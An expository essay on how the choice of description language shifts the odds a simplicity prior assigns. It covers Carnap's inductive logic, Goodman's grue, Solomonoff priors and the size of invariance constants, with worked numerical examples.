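# How the choice of description language changes what a simplicity prior favors

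## How a simplicity prior turns length into probability

A simplicity prior assigns each hypothesis a probability before any data come in, based only on the length of its description. Longer descriptions get lower probabilities. This is the usual way of making Occam's razor, the old advice to prefer simpler explanations, precise enough to calculate with. Versions of the rule appear in statistics, machine learning theory and the philosophy of induction.

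The length of a hypothesis's description depends on the language it is written in. A formula that fills one line of algebra can take a paragraph of English. A description language is a set of symbols and rules that gives each hypothesis one or more written descriptions, each with a definite length. Changing the language changes these lengths, and therefore the probabilities that a simplicity prior assigns.

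Some researchers now propose to build AI systems on such priors. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict without pursuing goals. Its prior probability for a theory would fall exponentially with the number of bits needed to express the theory "in some chosen language", and the paper calls the choice of language an important question. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) want the prior to be "epistemically neutral" and give a bias toward short descriptions as their example, but a prior with that bias may not be neutral.

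### Odds and bits

A hypothesis, for present purposes, is any claim definite enough to give probabilities to observations. Its prior is its probability before the data, its likelihood is the probability it gives to the data actually observed, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Bayes' rule connects the three. The rule is simplest as a comparison of two hypotheses by their odds, meaning the ratio of their probabilities:

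posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of one hypothesis divided by that of the other. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds. Turing (2015) called this rule the factor principle in *The Applications of Probability to Cryptography*, a codebreaking paper from the Second World War that the British archives released decades later. He illustrated it with invented mortality figures. Suppose one man in five dies of heart failure, so the prior odds of heart failure are 1 to 4. Two thirds of those men die in bed, compared with a quarter of the men who die of other causes. Learning that a man died in bed multiplies the odds by 8/3, from 1 to 4 up to 2 to 3.

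Turing then added two more facts about the man. His father died of heart failure (a factor of 2.4), and his bedroom was on the ground floor (a factor of 10). If the facts are independent given the cause of death, their factors multiply. The product is 64, and the final odds are 16 to 1 for heart failure.

Codebreakers had to combine thousands of such factors, so Turing added their logarithms. His unit was the deciban, which uses powers of ten. The bit uses powers of two, so one bit of evidence doubles the odds. In bits, Turing's example comes out in whole numbers. Prior odds of 1 to 4 are minus 2 bits, the three facts add 6 bits, and the total of 4 bits is 16 to 1. Even a small number of bits can represent large odds. Ten bits are odds of 1,024 to 1, and twenty bits are more than a million to 1.

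### From length to weight

L(h) is the number of bits in the shortest description of hypothesis h. The standard simplicity prior gives h a weight of 2^−L(h), so each extra bit halves the weight. This weight equals the chance of producing that description by tossing a fair coin for each bit, because each of the L(h) tosses has a one-half chance of giving the right bit.

The difference in length between two hypotheses therefore determines their prior odds. If one is three bits shorter than the other, the prior favors it 8 to 1. The posterior log-odds, in bits, are the difference in length plus the base-2 logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

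Weights can serve as probabilities only if they add up to no more than 1. If every binary string may count as a description, the total is infinite, because the strings of each length add 1 to it. The two strings of length one weigh 1/2 each, the four strings of length two weigh 1/4 each, and so on. A prefix code, in which no complete description is the beginning of another, keeps the total from exceeding 1. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of four symbols A, B, C and D with the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111. Someone reading from left to right always knows where a codeword ends, so 0111010110 can only mean ADABC. The weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, which add up to 1.

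The weights in a prefix code never add up to more than 1, a result called the Kraft inequality. Each codeword corresponds to the numbers from 0 to 1 whose binary digits begin with that codeword. The codeword 10, for example, corresponds to the numbers that begin .10, which fill a quarter of the interval from 0 to 1. In general, a codeword of L digits corresponds to an interval of width 2^−L, its weight. Two of these intervals can overlap only if one codeword is the beginning of the other, which a prefix code doesn't allow, so they must all fit side by side within a length of 1. Conversely, for any list of lengths whose weights add up to 1 or less, there is a prefix code with exactly those lengths.

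This limits the number of short descriptions. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* that a hypothesis of length k or less takes up at least 2^−k of the line, which leaves room for at most 2^k such hypotheses. No language can describe more than 1,024 hypotheses in ten bits or fewer, for example. Once a language has filled the line, it can favor some hypotheses only by disfavoring others.

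Shortening one hypothesis's description can lengthen others by a lot or a little. Swapping the codewords for A and D in Bédard's code makes D's codeword two bits shorter and A's two bits longer. The increase can also be spread thinly across all the rivals. In any prefix language, we can reserve the codeword 0 for one chosen hypothesis and put a 1 in front of every other description. The result is still a prefix code, and each rival's description is only one bit longer. If the chosen hypothesis used to need 1,000 bits, it now needs one, and its odds against each rival have improved by 1,000 bits.

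*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) acknowledges that a language built for the purpose can give an arbitrarily complex string an arbitrarily short description. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) concedes that its main theorem about simplicity fails in a "degenerate" language of this kind, and adds that nobody has settled what a reasonable language is. The Kraft inequality allows a language to give any chosen hypothesis a short description, as long as it doesn't do so for every hypothesis at once.

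Probabilities can also be converted into lengths. For any prior, taking minus the base-2 logarithm of each probability and rounding up gives valid lengths for a prefix code. So choosing a description language amounts to choosing a prior, to within one bit of rounding. Sterkenburg (2026) says in *Solomonoff induction* that simplicity is relative to a way of measuring description length, just as high probability is relative to a probability distribution. Advice to prefer the shorter hypothesis does not determine a prior unless the language is specified.

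### The language shift

The language shift is the change in the log-odds between two hypotheses, measured in bits, when one description language is replaced by another. Suppose hypothesis H1 takes 3 bits in language A and hypothesis H2 takes 6. In language B, H1 takes 7 bits and H2 takes 4.

| Language | Length of H1 | Length of H2 | Prior odds, H1 to H2 | Odds after data worth 10 bits for H1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
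| A | 3 bits | 6 bits | 8 to 1 | 8,192 to 1 |
| B | 7 bits | 4 bits | 1 to 8 | 128 to 1 |

Switching from language A to language B shifts the prior log-odds by 6 bits, from 3 bits for H1 to 3 bits against it. A user of language B therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of H1 to reach even odds. To reach the odds at which a user of language A starts, they need a ratio of 64, which is the combined likelihood ratio of Turing's three facts about the dead man.

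Both users add the same number of bits for the same evidence, so the shift between them stays at 6 bits however much data they see, as the last column of the table shows. Data can still make the shift unimportant. At odds of 128 to 1 and 8,192 to 1, both users believe H1 with a probability above 99 percent, and few decisions would depend on the difference.

The amount of data needed to overcome a longer hypothesis's lower prior depends on how much the hypotheses' predictions differ. Suppose H1 says that a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, and H2 says that it is fair. If H1 is true, each toss provides an average of 0.029 bits of evidence for it, so overcoming a 6-bit disadvantage takes about 207 tosses. If the two hypotheses give the same probability to every possible observation, the likelihood ratio stays at 1 and no amount of data can overcome the disadvantage.

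In a middle case, two hypotheses agree on all the data so far but not on data still to come. Yang and colleagues study a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its training examples. Moving to a broader language does little harm to this learner's performance on new examples of the same kind, provided the broader language does not make the good rules much longer. But their guarantee does not ensure that the learner picks the same rule in both languages. If two rules fit the training examples perfectly but disagree on unfamiliar ones, the choice of language decides which prediction the learner makes.

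### When the descriptions are programs

Much of the theory treats descriptions as computer programs. A universal machine is a computer, or equivalently a programming language, that can imitate every other computer given a suitable program. Python and Lisp are both, in effect, universal machines. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that makes such a machine print it. Bédard gives the example of the first ten billion digits of π. Sending them one by one, at four bits each, takes forty billion bits, but a program that adds up a known series for π and stops at the right digit takes a few lines.

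The Solomonoff prior, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, applies the coin-tossing picture to a universal machine. The machine runs an endless stream of random bits as its program, and the prior probability of a data sequence is the chance that the output begins with that sequence. Random tosses produce a particular short program far more often than a particular long one, so sequences with short programs get more weight. Every program that produces the sequence adds to its probability, so that probability is at least 2^−L, where L is the length of the shortest such program.

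Measuring complexity by program length still depends on a choice of language, because someone has to choose the machine that runs the programs, called the reference machine. A string's complexities on any two reference machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the string, though that number can be large. In *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?*, Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) still ask which programming language to use, sixty years after Kolmogorov's definition.

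### A penalty that does not come from length

Bayesian statistics contains another razor that is easy to confuse with a simplicity prior. *It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) uses an old example, the motion of a falling ball. One law says that the distance fallen is ut + ½at², where u and a are unknown constants. A rival law adds a term ct³, where c is a third unknown constant. Neither law has a single likelihood, because the probability of the data depends on the values of the constants. A Bayesian averages the likelihood over the possible values, weighting each by its prior plausibility, and uses this average as the likelihood of the law.

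The average penalizes flexible models because, as MacKay (2003) explains in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, a simple model makes only a limited range of predictions, while a more powerful one has to spread its probability over many more possible data sets. In Fowlie's calculation, four measurements favor the quadratic law over the cubic law by factors of about 1.2, 2.9, 18 and 2, which multiply to about 120, or 7 bits. The third factor is the largest because the first two measurements have roughly fixed the quadratic law's constants, so it makes a sharp prediction, while the cubic law still allows a wide range of values.

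Those 7 bits depend on how widely the cubic coefficient might vary, not on the number of symbols in the formula. Fowlie gave the coefficient a spread of 50 m/s³. With a spread far below 1 m/s³, the penalty disappears, although the formula stays the same length. Rewriting both laws in a new notation also leaves the penalty unchanged, as long as their predictions stay the same. Rasmussen and Ghahramani (2000), in *Occam's Razor*, likewise observed that very large models sometimes perform well under Bayesian averaging, and could explain this only by measuring the complexity of the functions a model produces rather than the complexity of the model itself.

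The automatic penalty does not seem to remove the need for a simplicity prior, though some Bayesians think it does. Fowlie quotes with approval their view that Bayesians need no separate razor, since whatever is valid in it applies automatically. But the penalty comes from averaging the likelihood over a law's adjustable constants, and that average must still be multiplied by prior odds. If two laws have no adjustable constants, there is nothing to average over, and if they also predict the same data, only the prior odds can favor one over the other. In 1921, Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys assigned such odds by hand to favor simple laws. A description-length prior assigns them with a formula, which requires choosing a description language.

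The general theory puts no limit on how much the language matters. Switching between two languages that people might seriously use could shift the hypotheses they care about by 2 bits or 2,000, and one has to work out the size of the shift case by case. The available data may not be enough to outweigh it, and they cannot outweigh it if the rival hypotheses make the same predictions. When the data fall short, the conclusion depends on whether there is a good reason to prefer one of the languages.

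## Carnap's inductive logic: predictions that change when a predicate is added

From 1942 until his death in 1970, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap worked mainly on a theory of induction in which one can calculate the effect of the language exactly. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he set out to measure, by logic alone, how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. He distinguished this sense of probability from long-run frequency, which only observation can establish. He called the support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h the degree of confirmation, written c(h, e). Deductive logic covers the case in which e entails h. Carnap wanted a logic of partial entailment, in which a statement such as c(h, e) = 3/4 would follow from definitions, as a theorem does.

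Carnap's *On Inductive Logic* (1945) had already outlined the system for very simple languages. Such a language has a name for each individual and a few primitive predicates, words like "red" that are true or false of each individual.

### Equal weights for states or for structures

A state description records whether each individual has each primitive predicate, so it describes a world as fully as the language allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* works through a language with one predicate, B, and four individuals, a, b, c and d, which has 16 state descriptions. A structure description records only how many individuals there are of each kind. This language has five, one for each number of Bs from zero to four. The structure description with two Bs covers six state descriptions, the one with three Bs covers four, and the one with four Bs covers one.

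Carnap gave every state a positive weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the states in which it is true, and c(h, e) is the share of e's weight that falls in states where h is also true. The choice of weights therefore determines every probability and every value of c.

Giving all states equal weight makes learning impossible, though it may look neutral. Carnap later called this measure m† (m-dagger). Suppose a, b and c all turn out to be B. Two states remain, one in which d is B and one in which it is not. They have equal weight, so the probability that d is B is 1/2, as it was at the start. In Carnap's larger example, with 100 observed individuals, the probability that the next one has the property stays at 1/2 whether all, half or none of the 100 had it. Carnap rejected this measure, which he thought Wittgenstein had proposed in the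 *Tractatus*.

Carnap's own measure, m*, gives each structure equal weight and then divides that weight equally among the structure's states. In the example, each structure gets 1/5. The state in which all four are B is the only one in its structure, so it gets the full 1/5. The four states with three Bs share 1/5, so each gets 1/20. Once a, b and c are found to be B, the odds that d is B are 1/5 to 1/20, or 4 to 1.

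Converting m*'s probabilities into description lengths shows that it is a simplicity prior. The all-B state takes 2.3 bits, a state with three Bs takes 4.3, and a state with two takes 4.9, whereas under m† every state takes 4 bits. The m* lengths match a description that gives the number of Bs first and then their arrangement, so uniform worlds need almost no bits for the arrangement.

Carnap thought there were compelling reasons for m* to be symmetric, meaning that exchanging the names of two individuals should not change a state's weight. He did not think any such reasons established equal weights for structures, a choice he defended only by its consequences. In 1950 he said that better measures might well turn up.

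### Ten observations in several languages

With p primitive predicates, each individual belongs to one of k = 2^p basic kinds. If the predicates are "red" and "round", the four kinds are red and round, red and not round, round and not red, and neither. The width w of a property is the number of basic kinds that count as having it, so "red" has width 2 in this language. If s_M of s observed individuals have property M, then under c*, the confirmation function based on m*, the probability that the next individual has M is

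(s_M + w) / (s + k)

This is the frequency of M one would find after adding one imaginary individual of each basic kind to the sample.

Carnap introduced width to remove a contradiction. Laplace's rule of succession, which Carnap criticized, assigns every property the probability (s_M + 1)/(s + 2). Before any observations, that is 1/2 each for "red", "blue" and "green", but three incompatible colors cannot each have probability 1/2. Under c*, a property has a lower initial probability if fewer kinds of object satisfy it. With three primitive predicates, the initial probability is 1/8 for having all three and 7/8 for having at least one. This makes the probabilities within a language consistent, but they depend on how many kinds the language distinguishes.

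Suppose that ten individuals have been examined and all of them are P.

| Primitive predicates | Basic kinds (k) | Kinds that are P (w) | Probability that the next is P | Odds | Unbroken run needed for odds of 11 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 11/12 | 11 to 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 12/14 | 6 to 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 14/18 | 3.5 to 1 | 40 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | 522/1,034 | 1.02 to 1 | 5,120 |

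The prediction changes because each new predicate doubles the number of imaginary individuals, half of whom lack P. Nobody has learned which of the added predicates apply to the ten individuals, but this information would not affect the probability of P. That probability is the sum of the probabilities of all the kinds that are P, and the counts for those kinds add up to ten however the individuals are divided among them.

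Going from one predicate to three shifts the log-odds by about 1.7 bits. For two hypotheses with fixed likelihoods, the shift would be present from the start and stay constant. Here all the languages start at even odds for P, but their users learn different amounts from each observation. As an unbroken run gets longer, the shift approaches one bit for each added predicate, even though the probabilities all approach 1. If the sample is mixed, the odds in every language approach the observed ratio, and the shift approaches zero.

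Carnap accepted in 1950 that a degree of confirmation depends on the language system as well as the evidence, but others saw this dependence as a defect. *Descriptive completeness and inductive methods* (1964) credits the philosopher Wesley Salmon with showing that c* and a class of similar functions give incompatible values to the same sentences in languages with different predicates.

### What the lambda-continuum repairs

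In *The Continuum of Inductive Methods* (1952), Carnap replaced the single function c* with a family of them. Each has a value of a parameter λ (lambda), and the probability that the next individual has M becomes

(s_M + λw/k) / (s + λ)

The number of imaginary individuals is now λ, and a fraction w/k of them have M. Setting λ equal to k gives c* again. An infinite λ gives m†, under which observations do not change predictions. When λ is 0, only the observed frequency counts, so three successes in three trials make a fourth certain, a result Carnap had already called "hardly acceptable".

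If λ stays at 2 in every language, adding predicates no longer changes the prediction in the table. P covers half of the basic kinds however many predicates the language has, so the probability after ten observations is always 11/12.

Predictions still depend on the language, because w/k depends on which predicates are primitive. For a population of adults, one language might have the single primitive "bachelor", while another has "male" and "married" and defines a bachelor as a male who is not married. Bachelors are one of two kinds in the first language, so w/k is 1/2, and one of four in the second, so w/k is 1/4. If λ is 2 and the first ten people observed are all bachelors, the odds that the next person is a bachelor are 11 to 1 in the first language and 7 to 1 in the second.

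Logic does not supply the value of λ either. Setting λ to 20 instead of 2 lowers the probability of another P after ten Ps from 11/12 to 2/3, a difference of about 2.5 bits in log odds. In 1952 Carnap compared an inductive method to a saw or a car, which its owner replaces if it proves unsatisfactory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later preferred a more principled approach, in which one first chooses a theoretical framework and then an inductive method in the light of it.

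### The probability of a law

The choice of language affects general laws far more than single predictions. Suppose the world contains 1,000 individuals, ten of which have been examined, all P. Under c*, the probability that all 1,000 are P is 1 in 91 in the language with one predicate, about 1 in 6,400 with two, and about 1 in 18 million with three. Going from one predicate to three shifts the law's probability by 17.6 bits, compared with 1.7 bits for the prediction about the next individual. The law combines 990 further predictions, and the small differences between languages multiply across them.

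In a larger world the shift is larger, and the law's probability is lower in every language. In an infinite world the law's probability is zero for every positive finite λ, however many positive instances anyone has seen.

Carnap replied that people who rely on a law do not need the law itself to be probable. An engineer who trusts the laws of mechanics is betting that this bridge will conform to them, and perhaps that every bridge in the next thousand years will, but not that every point of space and time will. Carnap measured the reliability of a law by the probability that its next instance will conform, which does approach 1. That is enough for building bridges, but a physicist may still want to give a law some probability of being true, which c* does not allow.

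In 1966 the logician Jaakko Hintikka found a way to give "Everything is P" a positive starting probability. He first assigned probabilities to inventories, each of which lists the basic kinds that have members, with all other kinds empty. "Everything is P" is true under every inventory that lists only P kinds, so it starts with their combined probability, and an unbroken run of observed Ps can raise that probability close to 1.

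The law's prior probability still depends on the language. In the simplest version, all inventories have the same prior probability. With one predicate there are three inventories (only Ps, only non-Ps, or both), and the odds on the law are 1 to 2. With two predicates, the law is true in 3 of the 15 inventories, so the odds are 1 to 4. With three, it is true in 15 of 255, and the odds are 1 to 16. If the predicates distinguish k kinds of individual, the law's disadvantage is k/2 bits. Ten predicates distinguish 1,024 kinds, which makes the disadvantage 512 bits. Data can overcome this disadvantage under Hintikka's method, but not under c* in an infinite world. Even with Hintikka's method, an extra predicate can greatly increase the amount of data needed.

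### Grue

In all these cases the languages agree on which prediction the evidence supports, but Nelson Goodman found a pair that disagree even about that. In *A Query on Confirmation* (1946), he imagined someone who draws one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE Day, and gets a red one every time. A marble is S if it is red and was drawn by VE Day, or is not red and was drawn later. All ninety-nine marbles are therefore both red and S, but the next marble will be S only if it is not red.

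Under c*, in a language whose only primitive is "red", the probability that the next marble is red is 100/101. In a language whose only primitive is "S", the probability that it is S is 100/101, so the probability that it is red is 1/101. The log-odds of red differ by 13.3 bits between the two languages. This difference is zero before the first draw and 6.6 bits after nine draws, and it grows with each red marble drawn up to VE Day.

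Goodman pointed out that width does not help, because all primitive predicates have the same width. Carnap and the other theorists Goodman was criticizing required primitives to be logically independent, so "red" and "S" cannot both be primitives in the same language. But Goodman saw no reason why a language with only "S" should be less admissible than one with only "red".

Even symmetry depends on the predicate. Suppose three marbles are drawn, the third after VE Day. In one possible world they are red, red and not red, and in another they are red, not red and red. Both worlds have two red marbles, so someone who uses "red" must give them equal weight. In terms of S, the first world has three S marbles and the second has one, so m* gives the first world three times the weight.

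Goodman's later and better-known version concerns emeralds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014) defines a thing as *grue* if someone examines it before a certain time t and it is green, or if nobody examines it before t and it is blue. *Bleen* is the same with the colors exchanged. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. For an emerald first examined after t, the first hypothesis predicts green and the second predicts blue.

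For English speakers, "grue" is an artificial, compound word with a date in its definition. But someone whose primitives are "grue" and "bleen" has to define "green" using the date: a thing is green if someone examines it before t and it is grue, or if nobody does and it is bleen. The two sets of definitions have exactly the same form. If one measures simplicity by length, "all emeralds are green" is shorter in English, while "all emeralds are grue" is shorter in the other language. Nothing in the syntax distinguishes the two languages, because swapping "green" with "grue" and "blue" with "bleen" turns either into the other.

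### Carnap's replies

Carnap had required the primitive predicates to be complete, meaning that they suffice to express every qualitative property of the individuals. Under this requirement, any language in the table that lacks some of the predicates is inadequate, so the languages do not have equal standing. *Descriptive completeness and inductive methods* defends c* on these lines. It argues that languages conflict only when at least one of them is insufficiently complete, and that two equally complete languages cannot conflict.

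Suppose we replace the primitives P and Q with P and R, where R means that P and Q are both true or both false. The four basic kinds of individual stay the same, so c* gives the same predictions. Its predictions depend on how the language sorts individuals into kinds, and many changes of vocabulary don't change that sorting.

But nobody has the complete list of the world's basic properties that the requirement demands, and if the list is long, observations barely change c*'s predictions. With twenty primitives there are over a million basic kinds, and ten Ps in a row raise the odds that the next individual is P only from even to about 1.00002 to 1. Completeness also gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue", since "grue", "bleen" and a date can express anything that "green", "blue" and the date can.

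Carnap had a separate answer to grue: induction should use only purely qualitative predicates, whose definitions mention no particular place, time or individual. But as the exchange of definitions shows, whether a definition of "green" has to mention a time depends on which predicates one starts with. A defender can reply that people can see that an emerald is green without knowing the date, but they need the date to tell whether it is grue. That does seem to be a real difference, but it is a fact about human eyes, and a logic that relies on it is no longer a logic of syntax alone. In his late work, Carnap treated the matter as a choice between linguistic frameworks, and he regarded that choice as an important problem for applied inductive logic.

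In that late work, part of it published after his death, he also added geometry to the language. Colors, for example, form a space with distances between them. The width of a predicate is the size of its region in that space, and evidence about one color bears more on similar colors than on distant ones. This handles arbitrary subdivision well, because splitting "red" into "scarlet" and "crimson" adds a predicate but leaves the total size of the region unchanged.

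One still has to choose how to measure size. In the range of colors from 400 to 700 nanometers, for example, the band from 600 to 700 takes up a third if measured by wavelength but two ninths if measured by frequency. Both scales are standard in physics, and the choice between them changes the prior odds by 0.8 bits. Geometry alone also does not exclude grue, because one can build a space in which grue things lie close together. To reject that space, one needs a reason to think that the distances in ours correspond to real similarities. David Lewis later held that some properties are natural regardless of language, which would supply such a reason if true.

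### Entrenchment

Goodman distinguished "green" from "grue" by how people have used the words. People have made a great many predictions about unexamined cases using "green" and hardly any using "grue", so he called "green" the better *entrenched* predicate. Suppose two hypotheses conflict, and each has some support, no counterexamples and cases left to examine. Under Goodman's rule, the one with the better entrenched predicates overrides the other. The rule still allows new scientific vocabulary, because a new predicate can inherit entrenchment from a suitably related older one.

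The rule gives the right answer about emeralds, but it is less clear that it gives a reason for that answer. Entrenchment depends on how often people have relied on a predicate, so a community that had always spoken of grue would get the opposite answer from the same rule. The past success of predictions about green things does not supply a reason either, because if they all came true before t, so did the corresponding predictions about grue things. This might not have troubled Goodman, who thought that justifying induction means bringing our rules and our considered judgments into agreement, and that nobody can do more.

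As stated, entrenchment only ranks predicates, but one could turn it into a prior by giving frequently used predicates shorter codewords. If "green" had appeared in one past prediction in a thousand and "grue" in one in a billion, the codeword for "green" would be about 20 bits shorter. Such a prior would describe the habits of whoever made the predictions, which may or may not lead to accurate predictions.

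### From predicates to programs

Goodman's 1946 paper has a second example, in which the language determines whether anyone can learn a pattern at all. A machine tosses out one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. After 96 balls, we want the probability that the next three will be non-red, non-red and red. If the individuals are single balls and the only predicate is "red", c* gives about 0.15, because it depends only on the number of red balls and not on their order. If the individuals are groups of three balls and the predicate is "non-red, non-red, red", all 32 groups so far satisfy it, and c* gives 33/34. Goodman made the same point using a rival theory of confirmation.

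Someone who thinks of a pattern in advance can add a predicate for it, but nobody can do this for every pattern. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved in 1963 that for any computable confirmation function of Carnap's type, there is a computable regularity that someone using the function would never accept, even if every observation fits it.

Ray Solomonoff, who had studied with Carnap in Chicago, replaced predicates with programs. His 1964 paper states the problem in Carnap's terms, as finding the degree of confirmation of the next symbol given the sequence so far, and acknowledges Carnap's influence. Putnam's result does not apply to the Solomonoff prior because no program can compute that prior. Every computable pattern, including "every third ball is red" and "green until t, then blue", has a program and therefore some weight. But the weights depend on the reference machine, and on some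 machines the program for grue is shorter than the program for green.

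## Universal programming languages: the invariance theorem and the size of its constant

In Carnap's system, two languages can disagree about a law by more and more bits as the world gets larger. With universal machines there is a limit to the disagreement, because each machine can imitate the others. Write K_U(x) for the Kolmogorov complexity of a string x when U is the reference machine. The invariance theorem holds that for any two universal machines U and V there is a number c such that, for every string x,

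K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The number c is the invariance constant. It depends on the two machines but not on x.

### The proof

Because U is universal, some string i serves as an interpreter for V. When U reads i followed by any program p, it does whatever V would do with p alone. Now take any string x, and let p be V's shortest program for it, which has length K_V(x). U prints x when given i followed by p, so it has a program for x whose length is the length of i plus K_V(x). U's shortest program for x can't be longer than this one. The theorem follows, with c equal to the length of i. The same interpreter works for every x, so c does not depend on x.

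The same argument applies to programs that compute the probabilities of observations instead of printing a string, so it covers hypotheses too. Müller's *Defining Algorithmic Probability or Complexity in a Machine-Independent Way is Impossible* calls the length of the shortest interpreter for V on U the emulation complexity of V. This length is the smallest constant that the proof can give.

On a prefix machine, U must be able to detect where the interpreter ends and V's program begins, and marking that boundary takes extra bits. Leyva-Acosta, Acuña Yeomans and Hernandez-Quiroz (2024), in *An additively optimal interpreter for approximating Kolmogorov prefix complexity*, prove the theorem for a small programming language called IMP2, in which every possible piece of code has a number. A program begins with a run of 1s that gives the length of this number in binary, then a 0, then the number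 itself. A number with b binary digits therefore takes 2b + 1 bits. Their example code for computing 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 fills five short lines, but its number has 90 decimal digits, so encoding it takes nearly 600 bits. Bédard describes a shorter encoding, which states the length in binary and uses the run of 1s only to give the number of digits in that length. This would reduce the total to about 314 bits. Both encodings are standard, and using the shorter one almost halves the encoded length of any long interpreter.

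The proof also requires U to accept V's program bit for bit, which some Turing-complete languages do not allow. Stay's *Very simple Chaitin machines for concrete AIT* gives the example of Iota, whose programs must have the shape of a complete branching tree. Too few bit strings have that shape, so Iota's overhead grows with the length of the string. By Stay's count of the trees, some million-bit strings need at least 30 extra bits, and longer strings need more. No constant is large enough for every string, so the theorem does not apply to Iota.

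### The bound on the language shift

Prior odds depend on the difference between two description lengths, so bounding how much a change of language can alter them requires a constant for each direction of translation. Suppose that moving from V to U lengthens any description by at most c bits, and that moving from U to V lengthens any description by at most d bits. The second bound means that moving from V to U shortens any description by at most d bits. The odds change most when one hypothesis's description becomes c bits longer and its rival's becomes d bits shorter, so the language shift between any two hypotheses is at most c + d bits. If the interpreters take 300 and 200 bits, the shift is at most 500 bits.

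The shift in odds between two hypotheses can easily be smaller than the constant c allows. If the shortest way to describe anything in U were to run V's shortest program through an interpreter, every description would be exactly c bits longer in U than in V, and no odds would change. The odds shift only if U has a shortcut for one hypothesis that it lacks for the other.

The theorem bounds the difference between a string's complexities on two machines, but does not imply that the difference vanishes for long strings. The theorem is sometimes taken to mean that the choice of machine stops mattering for such strings. For example, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) write in *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* that complexity values on two machines "converge at the limit". A difference of 300 bits does shrink as a percentage,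 from 30 percent of a complexity of 1,000 bits to 0.03 percent of a complexity of a million bits, but the odds depend on the number of bits, not the percentage.

### Machines built to favor one string

The constant can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair of machines. Müller shows this with a string s of a million coin tosses. On an ordinary machine, which he calls U_nice, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. He then defines a machine U_bad, which prints s if its program is the single bit 0. If the program begins with 1, U_bad ignores that bit and runs the rest as U_nice would. U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with one extra bit in front. But the complexity of s on U_bad is 1, and the probability that random bits make U_bad print s is above 1/2, compared with about 2^−1,000,000 on U_nice.

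This builds the trick of reserving the codeword 0 for a favorite hypothesis into a programming language. For every string, whatever its length, there is a universal machine that prints it from a one-bit program. The trick can also reverse the order of any two strings, because we can give the one-bit program to whichever was more complex. Switching from U_nice to U_bad changes the complexity of s relative to any other string by about a million bits, almost exactly what the two-constant bound allows. One constant is a single bit, and the other is about a million bits because U_nice cannot simulate U_bad without a copy of s. Müller hoped to use this asymmetry to identify natural machines, but proved that his method fails for the set of all computers.

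No machine can do the same for a great many strings at once, because the Kraft inequality allows at most 2^k strings to have programs of k bits or fewer. So on any machine, fewer than one in a million of the strings that are a million bits long can have a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself.

A similar argument limits how much prior probability a change of machine can move. Suppose V's programs for some set of strings are all at least m bits shorter than U's. Each string then has at least 2^m times as much weight on V as on U. The weights on V add up to at most 1, so the strings' combined weight on U is at most 2^−m. If V's programs are at least 20 bits shorter, that combined weight is less than one millionth.

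So a hypothesis drawn at random from the old prior would almost never gain 20 bits. But in practice people argue about a handful of hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and a designer can build a language that gives any one of those a short description.

### How long real interpreters are

Theorists usually leave the invariance constant unspecified. Gregory Chaitin, one of the founders of the field, proposed working with particular machines and proving theorems with actual numbers in them. John Tromp designed a language for this purpose and described it in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (2006). It is a binary version of the lambda calculus, a notation in which everything is a function and the only operation is applying one function to another. The bits 00 begin the definition of a function, 01 applies one function to another, and a run of 1s followed by a 0 stands for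 a variable. The function that returns its input unchanged is written 0010.

In 2006, Tromp's interpreter for this language, written in the language itself, took 210 bits, and the universal machine he built from it took 236. He later reduced the universal machine to 232 bits in *Binary Lambda Calculus*. He also collected or wrote several other interpreters, including some for combinatory logic, a variable-free relative of the lambda calculus, and for Brainfuck, a deliberately awkward language with eight instructions. The figure for C comes from the IOCCC, a contest for obscure C programs, where an interpreter for Tromp's language takes 650 bytes, not counting whitespace used for layout.

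| Language interpreted | Language of the interpreter | Size in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic | Binary lambda calculus | 124 |
| Binary lambda calculus | Binary lambda calculus | 210 |
| Combinatory logic | Combinatory logic | 263 |
| Brainfuck | Binary lambda calculus (byte version) | 829 |
| Brainfuck | Brainfuck | 1,269 |
| Binary lambda calculus | C | 5,200 |
| Turing machines | Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 |

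An invariance constant comes from an interpreter for one language written in another, so only three of these figures apply directly. An interpreter written in the language it interprets shows how compact that language is, but the constant between a language and itself is zero. The smallest of the three figures is 124 bits. Adding a few bits to connect the interpreter to its input, moving from combinatory logic to the lambda calculus lengthens any description by at most about 130 bits. If one hypothesis gained 124 bits on its rival, the odds between them would change by a factor of about 2 × 10^37.

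Tromp doesn't give an interpreter in the opposite direction for any of the three pairs, so the bound on the shift remains incomplete. He leaves the Brainfuck case as an exercise for "die-hard Brainfuck programmers". The 829-bit figure also depends on how we measure the length of Brainfuck programs. Tromp's interpreter reads each instruction as an eight-bit character, although three bits are enough to tell eight instructions apart. If we count three bits per instruction, moving to the lambda calculus adds five bits per instruction to the 829, unless someone adds a routine to unpack the three-bit instructions.

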